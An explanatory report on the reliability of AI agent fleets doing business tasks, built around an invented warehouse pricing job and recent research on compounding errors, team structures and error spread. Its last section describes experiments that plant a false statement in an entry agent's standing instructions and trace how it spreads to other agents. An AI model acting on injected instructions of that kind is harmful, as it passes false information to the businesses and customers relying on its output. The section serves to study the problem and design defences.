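# Fleets of AI agents doing business work without human review: how financial models, research and code go wrong, and what catches the errors

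## What an agent fleet is and how its errors add up

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor. A fleet is a group of agents working for one organisation, in parallel or in sequence, often on each other's output. Companies use fleets for research, financial modelling, software and daily operations. Some of the agents' output reaches customers or live systems before a person has read it.

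Fleets tend to grow out of single agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe departments that automate their work separately and then need to connect their agents. For example, the agent that processes new hires depends on the one that grants computer access and the one that sets up payroll. They warn that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. Mistakes pass from agent to agent, and people who delegate work to a network of agents have fewer chances to check it.

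### An invented job

An imaginary company rents out refrigerated warehouse space and wants to quote prices on its website. A research agent gathers market data on competitors' rates, occupancy and electricity prices. A modelling agent uses the data to forecast costs and demand in a spreadsheet. A coding agent turns the forecast into a pricing tool, which then goes live. A fourth agent, the orchestrator, divides the job among the other three and assembles their results. Not every fleet has an orchestrator, and the structure of the team measurably affects how many errors get through.

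A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and memory, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the two as separate because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. The harness can also cause errors itself. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents under an orchestrator, and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had cut the orchestrator off. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

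### Where a person can check the work

Someone at the warehouse company could read the market figures before the modelling agent uses them, go through the spreadsheet before the coding agent starts, or try out the tool before it goes live. Each of these is a form of approval, which means the next action waits until a person agrees. Only approval is human review in the strict sense, where a person examines an output or action before it takes effect.

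Monitoring happens while the agents work. A manager watches their actions, or the quotes as they go out, and can halt the agents. But the agents don't wait for approval, and halting them doesn't take back quotes already sent. Auditing happens afterwards. Someone reads the trace (the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results) or compares last month's quotes with last month's electricity bill. An audit can lead to a better tool, but the company may still have to honour the contracts it has signed.

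Requiring a person to approve every action is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a fleet, and as Chen and colleagues observe, a long unattended run rules it out by definition. Many companies have so far avoided the problem by keeping runs short. In a survey of 86 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Auditing is also difficult because the traces are long. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, regard reading them by hand as untenable. When they asked language models to diagnose failed runs instead, the best, GPT-5.1, was right in 18.15% of cases. Their own tool converts the trace into a graph of steps, then has a model test each step against fixed conditions. It did better, but on the Magentic-One failures it located the decisive step at most 34% of the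 time.

### Silent failures

Suppose the research agent takes its electricity price from a page that is a year out of date. The figure has the right unit and a believable size. The spreadsheet and the code run normally, but every quote the tool produces is too low. This is a silent failure, which means a wrong output that triggers no error message or alarm. If the page had failed to load, the agent would have received an error and would probably have looked elsewhere.

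*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much error messages help agents notice faults. The experiment ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, such as trading, travel booking and file handling, and planted one fault in the agent's tools partway through a task. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. In other trials the tool call succeeded but returned altered content, either a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the altered content in 58.8%. The second figure somewhat overstates how well agents detected altered content, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked properly. Instructing agents to check every result made no difference on the one model family where Kraishan tried it.

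The altered values left the simulated systems in roughly the same state as a clean run would have, so testing that state would have shown little. Kraishan's explanation is that a value that an agent only reads affects what it reports rather than the state of the systems. This is still a problem for the warehouse company, because its modelling agent receives the research agent's report. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice more of the altered values.

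### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose the warehouse job takes 50 steps: 15 for the research, 20 for the forecast and 15 for the code. If each step is right with probability p and any error spoils the tool, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 98% a step, a 10-step job succeeds about 82% of the time and the whole 50-step job about 36% of the time. No agent is conspicuously bad, and the research agent delivers error-free figures about 74% of the time. The whole job succeeds less often because the three agents' success rates multiply.

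*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed with probability s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. If each step is right 98% of the time, the chance of success falls to one half after about 34 steps, and at 99% it does so after about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a lot on a long job. But for the 50-step job to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.9% of the time.

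If a checker, human or artificial, inspects every step and repairs 80% of the errors, the share of bad steps drops from 2% to 0.4%, and the job succeeds about 82% of the time. But if the checker can't detect half of the errors, perhaps because it consults the same outdated page as the research agent, and repairs 80% of the rest, it removes only 40% of all errors. The share of bad steps is then 1.2%, and the job succeeds about 55% of the time.

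| Steps | No checker | Checker repairs 80% of errors | Checker blind to half, repairs 80% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% | 89% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 55% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% | 30% |

A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first missed. Wang and colleagues express the chance that both miss an error as the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. Two checkers with independent 80% catch rates would bring the 50-step job's success rate to about 96%. Two that are blind to the same half of the errors would bring it to about 59%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not raise it past 61%. A lot of money therefore depends on whether agents that review other agents share their blind spots.

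The effect of a check also depends on where in the process it happens. If a person corrected every error in the market figures but checked nothing afterwards, the chance of a correct tool would rise from 36% to 49%, because 35 steps would remain unchecked.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation makes three assumptions, none of them quite true: that errors are independent, that agents cannot correct themselves, and that all steps are equally hard.

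Steps are not independent, because one error can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, one word at a time, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They then rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record held, the less accurate the models were on later turns, and larger models were no less affected. The effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before they answer, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. This mechanism may well be weaker in current agents. But agents in a fleet also share files, and better reasoning does not remove the errors that spread this way. Once the wrong electricity price is in the shared file, every step that uses the price is wrong.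 Dependence does not always lower the chance of success, though. If errors are concentrated in a few runs, more of the other runs are free of errors than p^n predicts.

Bi and colleagues note that strong agents sometimes repair an early mistake before it does harm. Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much this could help. At each step in the model, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive.

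Wang and colleagues' evidence from actual runs is less encouraging. They had Claude, a language model, annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind the mistake. This matters for the checker described above, which was supposed to repair errors as well as catch them. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out every run that a successful repair saved and can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

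Some steps have greater consequences than others. In the same 95 runs, the error typically entered early, and in the larger of the two collections studied, the median point of entry was 18% of the way through. A bigger problem for the arithmetic is that a step can become harder because the job around it is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, chains of simple calculations in two lengths, with identical opening steps. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when those steps were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger drop at greater lengths. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens, or word fragments. If this carries over to business tasks, a company cannot calculate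 the success rate of a long job by measuring p on a short one and raising it to the number of steps in the long one.

### Whether real agents follow the curve

Much of the debate rests on data that the research organisation METR published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which measures the length of a task by the time a human needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure per human minute fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. This is p^n in continuous form. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The fit is imperfect, because constant risk implies that the length an agent manages 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life, while METR had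 measured a quarter to a sixth.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Its new fits allowed the risk of failure to change during a task, and for every AI model that risk appeared to fall.

Zhao objects that a curve of success against length cannot establish this, and the objection seems right. For example, half of a company's jobs might be easy, with each step 99.5% likely to be correct, and half hard, with each step 95% likely to be correct. The risk per step is constant within every job. Yet about 43% of all 50-step jobs and 31% of all 100-step jobs would succeed, whereas a single constant risk would give 18% (43% squared) for the 100-step jobs. The long jobs that succeed are nearly all easy ones, so the average risk seems to decline. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao's reanalysis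 of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that risk falls within tasks. For some of the stronger models it pointed to rising risk, but only on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one, and that assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments.

Tests that set the number of steps directly only partly support p^n. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on four synthetic tasks and found that p^n described the decline better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But p^n assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, and within long runs it fell on average from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On the task that required tools, some models also declined far more abruptly than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, which implies about 76% at 16 steps,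 but the measured rate was 13%. Mittal's models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old, so their success rates don't show how well agents of late 2026 perform. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, call independent compounding "a useful null model" but not a law, because long runs often either go well or derail completely, for reasons that researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

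Estimates differ most at the reliability a business would usually want. According to Ord, two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in the length of task they predict an agent can complete 99% of the time. A company that needs its pricing tool to be right 99 times in 100 would have to test it by running the full-length job many times and comparing the results with answers it already knows are correct.

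## One agent or several: a controlled comparison of 260 set-ups

The warehouse company divided its pricing job among four agents, but it could have given the whole job to one. A single agent can't lose findings in a handover, but no second agent looks at its work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches under controlled conditions. The researchers, from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, tested five ways of organising agents on six benchmarks. The revised paper covers 260 set-ups, each combining one model, one way of organising agents and one benchmark.

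### Five structures and a loosely matched budget

The single agent works through the task in one continuous loop, with its earlier steps in view. The teams normally have three working agents, all running the same model:

- In an independent team, the three agents attempt the task without any contact, and a final step merges their answers.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out parts of the task, checks what comes back and can send the agents out again, for up to five rounds.
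- In a decentralised team, there is no orchestrator. The agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus.
- In a hybrid team, there is an orchestrator, but the agents can also send each other a limited number of messages.

Two of the benchmarks are close to office work. Finance Agent has 50 questions for an entry-level analyst that would typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each, and WorkBench has 100 tasks involving email, calendars and customer records. BrowseComp-Plus has 100 questions whose answers are scattered across websites, and PlanCraft has 100 crafting problems from the video game Minecraft. In the remaining two, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, agents repair real software and carry out tasks on a computer's command line, respectively. Both are expensive to run, so Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each. The strongest models in the main comparison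 were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now more than a year old. The programming results also include Gemini 3 Flash.

Every structure used the same prompts and tools. The paper also describes the computing budget as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the match was loose. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, whereas the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 between them. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralised team 27.7. Single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, according to the paper. Since the two succeeded about equally often overall, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of a team's advantage on a given task may therefore come from doing more work rather than from dividing it up.

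### Gains on financial analysis, losses on planning

The results vary widely between tasks. The last column gives the relative change in success rate, from the worst of the four teams to the best.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team | All four teams against one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | +57% to +81% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
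| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | −70% to −39% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 27.8% | 32.2% | −19% to +2% |

The traces suggest that teams did so well on financial analysis because each agent could do its part without the others' results. In one example, an agent analysed the news about a company, another read its regulatory filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. The orchestrator combined their findings at the end.

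The work in PlanCraft does not divide this way. Every crafting step uses up materials, which changes the inventory the next step depends on. If three agents share the work, they have to keep each other informed about the inventory, and each message only summarizes what its sender knows. According to Kim and colleagues, tracking the inventory and checking the constraints used most of the tokens before the agents could communicate.

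Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between Finance Agent and PlanCraft to how easily the work divides. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. Complexity alone can't account for the difference, because they gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft). But they did not vary how divisible a single task was while holding everything else fixed, and the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including how well a single agent does on them.

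If the explanation is right, the warehouse company could reasonably split its market research among several agents, because competitors' rates, occupancy and electricity prices can be looked up separately. It should probably leave the forecast to one agent, since most formulas in a spreadsheet depend on earlier cells.

### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues use "error amplification" for two quantities, so the paper's most striking figures are easy to misread. These are 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams. Both are trace-level amplification, an estimate of extra work derived from the tokens in the agents' traces. Task-level amplification is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. The last column below shows task-level amplification, calculated from the paper's average success rates, which seem to cover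 only the four benchmarks in its first version.

| Structure | Success rate | Trace-level amplification | Task-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Suppose a single agent prepares 100 quotes and gets 50 wrong, and its traces contain 1,000 tokens of mistaken work. An independent team prepares the same quotes, gets 59 wrong and produces 17,200 tokens of mistaken work. Trace-level amplification is 17.2, but task-level amplification is 59/50, or about 1.2. Reading 17.2 as a ratio of failures would imply 860 wrong quotes out of 100. That ratio can't exceed 2 here, because the single agent already gets half the quotes wrong.

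Teams whose agents communicated made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams were especially good at retaining facts established earlier, with an omission rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams, however, accumulated more rounding and unit-conversion errors than single agents.

Trace-level amplification had no detectable effect on success once the analysis included other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). The better reason to avoid independent teams is therefore their success rate, which was almost ten points lower than a single agent's. Neither measure shows how a single planted error spreads from agent to agent, which requires a different kind of experiment.

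### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets more than about 45% of tasks right. The figure comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 set-ups. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

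A simple model shows how such a ceiling could arise. Suppose a team completes 18% of the tasks that a single agent would fail, and fails 22% of those the single agent would complete. If the single agent succeeds 45% of the time, then in every hundred tasks the team gains 18% of 55 and loses 22% of 45, or about ten each. If the single agent succeeds 90% of the time, the team gains about two tasks and loses about twenty, so its success rate is 18 points lower. The 18% and 22% are invented, but they give the same break-even point as the fitted equation.

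The evidence for the precise figure is weak. The coefficient of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other coefficient held fixed, the break-even point could lie from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The coefficient of −0.236 is not statistically significant after a correction for the fact that results from the same benchmark are not independent (p = 0.105, compared with 0.004 before the correction). WorkBench is also an exception to the rule, because decentralised teams did slightly better on it even though single agents got 62.9% of its tasks right.

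Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and programming benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of them. But the check compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams had done best, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* A company has to choose its structure before seeing the results. In the nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, the centralised team did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two.

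Chance can also produce the pattern. If a team and a single agent both truly succeed 45% of the time, the single agent will still score at most 35% or at least 55% on 20 tasks about half the time. The team will probably look better when the single agent scores that low and worse when it scores that high, so extra agents seem to help weak performers even though they make no difference. Some gains are harder to dismiss as chance. GPT-5 nano repaired 5% of the SWE-bench problems alone and 35% in a centralised team.

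In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems about right.

### How well the equation predicts

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among set-ups left out of the fitting. A much simpler version using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little predictive power.

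Choosing a structure is easier than predicting a success rate, and the equation picked the best structure for 87% of the set-ups left out. Kim and Liu (2026) describe this as a result on "unseen tasks" in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's announcement of the paper's first version. The revised paper claims the result only for the kinds of task that the equation was fitted to. Kim and colleagues also applied the equation to three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that a hybrid team would do best with all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did best each time.

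Larger teams do not clearly help either. The number of turns grew with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for building web applications, with token use per agent lowest at around eight agents. Total token use still rose as teams grew, and low token use per agent doesn't show that the applications contained fewer errors.

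A company might mix strong and weak models to save money. In Kim and colleagues' small trial on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with mixed models scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Teams that mixed models from one company did slightly better with the stronger model as a worker than as the orchestrator.

### Later experiments

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Their team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent with sole access to the tools and an adviser on company policy. The team could use about four times as many output tokens per conversation as a single agent typically needed. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the main technical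 checks, and tied in the other. In two of the 12, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team did 13 and 22 points worse.

Most of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of budget. Without a budget limit, the team matched the single agent in one of those two combinations, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and remained 10 points behind in the other. The team made 43 wrongful changes to customers' records and the single agent made 55, in 1,950 conversations each. Dividing the work was also supposed to prevent these errors, but the difference could easily be chance. The number of conversations that failed because a necessary change was never made rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team.

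This team had a serious flaw, which Yang and Shi disclose. The orchestrator could not see the tool definitions, and when it ordered a change to a record, the agent that used the tools carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. A correction raised that share to 72% in a very small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. They also gave a single agent the same routine of planning and reviewing each action. In one of the two combinations below 45%, that agent succeeded 36% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The routine was apparently not the problem there, which leaves dividing the work or hiding the tool definitions as the cause.

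Other comparisons also mostly favour single agents. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams equal allowances of thinking tokens on questions that require several connected facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of questions, a team working in sequence scored 46% against the single agent's 33% when the allowance was 100 tokens, but the single agent was slightly ahead from 1,000 tokens upwards. The allowances were requests, and the model did not always use them in full. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. A single agent can also provide some of a team's specialisation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills could come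 close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, as long as the library did not contain too many easily confused skills.

The most relevant result in favour of teams comes from a pilot study on value-added tax, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026). A team of agents that divided the decision was right 83% of the time, compared with 76.5% for a single agent with a longer prompt meant to match the team's token budget. The extra tokens had improved the single agent by at most one percentage point, which suggests that dividing the work made the difference. But 40 cases were too few to rule out that the token budget explained the gap.

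### What this implies for stronger models

No comparison as large as the one of 260 set-ups has tested the models of late 2026, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The simplest inference is that teams will become less useful as models improve, because a single agent will score above 45% on more tasks. The results for newer models are compatible with this. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best team. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* tested GPT-5.5 on decisions for a simulated Mars rover. A team used 3,160 tokens per decision, against 548 for one agent, and did no better overall.

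But the ceiling need not stay at 45%. In the simple model above, it depends on how many correct answers a team spoils, and stronger models may be better at dividing work and passing on findings. If the team still rescued 18% of failures but spoiled only 2% of successes, it would help until the single agent reached 90%. Companies also tend to give better models harder jobs, so the figure to compare with the ceiling is one agent's success rate on the particular job. For a financial model, that rate depends on how accurately the agent can build a whole workbook. The warehouse company would learn more from running a single agent and a team on the same past pricing jobs, with the same token budget, than from applying the 45% rule.

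## How one false statement spreads through a team of agents

To study how an error passes from one agent to the next, researchers have read the traces of failed runs. They have also planted a false statement in a team and recorded which agents relied on it. At the warehouse company, the false statement would be the year-old electricity price in the research agent's report.

### What the traces of failed runs contain

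The best-known classification of team failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It draws on more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents, and sorts failures into 14 modes in three groups. The first group is system design. ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, kept writing a Wordle game with a fixed word list even when the request ruled one out. The second is misalignment between agents. In one run, an agent had the required username format but did not pass it on to its supervisor, and the logins kept failing. The third is verification. A chess program passed shallow checks, such as whether the code compiled, but no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

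These examples come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but failures of checking still matter with newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs with Gemini 3 Flash and found incorrect verification in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. MAST is less suited to companies whose departments connect their own agents, because its traces come from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Some of its failure modes don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

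A MAST label describes a symptom, which can have several origins. Wang and colleagues gave the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their 95 failed runs. The failure began with a wrong decision in 16 of those runs, a fabrication in another 16 and a garbled handover in six. A company therefore can't work out from the label what a checker should look at.

MAST contains little about how agents influence each other when they discuss an answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) classifies the failures that occur in these discussions, based on 3,211 failed debates. In most of the debates, three to seven agents each answered a question alone, then saw each other's answers and could revise their own for up to five rounds. In 94.9% of the failed debates, the group missed a chance to repair an error. In 83.4%, it reached its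 decision in a flawed way, for instance by agreeing before anyone had checked the answer.

Pitre and colleagues also applied the taxonomy to 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But agents kept a wrong reading of the problem after a correction in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Some of this gap may come from the labelling, because the labelling prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the one for successful debates did not reveal the outcome.

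Larger groups were worse at preserving a correct minority answer, losing it in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% of those with seven. Access to evidence helped much more than extra agents, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several connected facts. These agents ran on open models, some very small, and exchanged arguments rather than files, so the figures apply only loosely to a fleet like the warehouse company's.

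### Planting one false statement

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in teams of three or four agents and followed it from message to message. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the team's entry agent. They repeated the experiment in six widely used frameworks.

An agent adopts the statement if its output presents the statement as true or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. Mentioning the statement only to reject it doesn't count. If the modelling agent calculates next year's costs from the old electricity price, it has adopted that price, even if it leaves the price out of its summary. Coverage is the share of agents that have adopted the statement. Xie and colleagues call it a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number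 of rounds.

The false statement reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and 89% of agents in the other. Adding a reviewer to the team did not reliably stop the spread. In the two frameworks built around a coordinating agent, a statement planted in the coordinator reached every agent, but one planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

The high figures probably overstate how readily agents believe one another. Agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, so an error placed there carries unusual authority. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message instead, it rarely reached the team's final output. The main exception was one framework working on multi-step mathematics, where the false claim reached the final output in 47% of runs.

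Xie and colleagues also argue that errors are harder to correct later. Teams accumulated 1.0 contaminated rounds when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. But this measure counts the erroneous material produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately.

### The update rule

Xie and colleagues treat a team as a network, in which a link from agent j to agent i means that i reads j's output. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the false statement in round t. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent relying on the statement passes it on to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent relying on the statement drops it in one round. The probability for the next round is then

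s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

where the product ∏ runs over all agents j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already relied on the statement and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not rely on the statement but takes it over from at least one other agent.

Suppose β is 0.67 and the modelling agent reads two reports that both use the old electricity price. The chance that it takes the price from neither is 0.33 × 0.33, or about 11%, so the chance that it adopts the price is about 89%. The rule treats the two reports as independent, even if both authors copied the price from the same page.

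### The condition for early growth

While all the probabilities are small, the rule simplifies. The factor 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1, because hardly any agent relies on the statement yet. Two agents will rarely pass it to the same reader in the same round, so the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the other agents' probabilities. For the whole team, this gives

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

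Here s(t) is the list of all agents' probabilities. The matrix A has a 1 for every link and a 0 everywhere else, and the identity matrix I leaves the list unchanged. If messages keep circulating, each multiplication by A eventually enlarges the list by an average factor called the spectral radius, ρ(A). The probabilities therefore grow by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. This factor exceeds 1 when

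βρ(A) > δ

A hub linked both ways to four agents has a spectral radius of 2. If the hub starts with a value of 1 and the others with 0, the first pass through the links gives each of the four a value of 1 and leaves the hub with 0. The second pass adds the four values at the hub, giving it 4. Two passes multiply the hub's value by 4, so each pass multiplies it by 2 on average, which is the spectral radius. With the fitted β of 0.67, the left side of the condition is 1.34. The recovery rate δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the condition holds for any possible δ.

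The table gives the fitted values for the four networks of five agents that Xie and colleagues tested, with spectral radii calculated from their descriptions.

| Network | ρ(A) | β | βρ(A) | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub linked both ways to four agents | 2 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 4 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |
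| Chain with random return links | 0, or 1 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0, or 0.85 to 1.47 | 0.020 | 82% |

These values come from a separate experiment in which Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword instead of a false statement. They counted an agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. Agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so the near-zero recovery rates are weak evidence of how often agents would correct a wrong electricity price. With δ so close to zero, almost any network that contains a loop satisfies the condition.

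The approximation is also of little use in a team of five, where a single infected agent already means 20% coverage. If the hub starts with the statement, the full rule predicts coverage of 74% after one round and 91% after two. By the second round, the approximation gives the other four agents probabilities above 1.

### Why the condition fails for a one-way chain

The warehouse job, which runs from research to forecast to code, is a chain of this kind. Each multiplication by A moves a value one agent along the chain, and after the last agent nothing remains. The spectral radius of A is therefore zero, so the condition predicts no growth, but coverage in the one-way chain reached 92%.

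The paper's appendix defines the chain as four links, each leading from one agent to the next, so a hidden loop can't explain the result. Adding random return links didn't increase the spread either, although a single such link creates a loop and raises the spectral radius to at least 1. Coverage with these links was 82%, ten percentage points lower than in the one-way chain.

The condition fails because the spectral radius describes what happens when messages circulate indefinitely, but the work in a chain of five agents ends after four handovers. If each handover gets one attempt and passes the statement on with a probability of 0.92, the five agents rely on it with probabilities of 1, 0.92, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.72. That is an average of 85%, without any long-run growth.

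Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use a calculation that suits such workflows better. They measure how strongly an error in each agent's input changes its output, enter these strengths in a matrix W, and add up the effects along paths of every length:

I + W + W² + … + W^L

where L is the number of links in the longest path. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, each turn counts as a separate point in the network, so the sum always ends. The method was good at ranking situations by how strongly an error affected the final output, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a regression that ignored the steps in between. It was much less good at predicting the size of the effect, where its average error was only slightly smaller than the regression's.

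Xie and colleagues' full update rule can in principle describe a chain too, but their fit is a weak test of the rule. They fitted two parameters to four measured points per network. They also started every agent in the model at the same probability, although the codeword had started with one agent. The first agent in a one-way chain reads nobody's output, so in the fitted model its probability can never rise above its starting value. When they fitted the rule to runs with false instructions, the typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword. They describe the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

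The number of agents that read the error directly may matter more for a company. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error in material that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the same kind of error was in one agent's input. A wrong electricity price is therefore likely to do more damage in a file that the whole fleet reads than in a message to a single agent.

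### Tracking where claims come from

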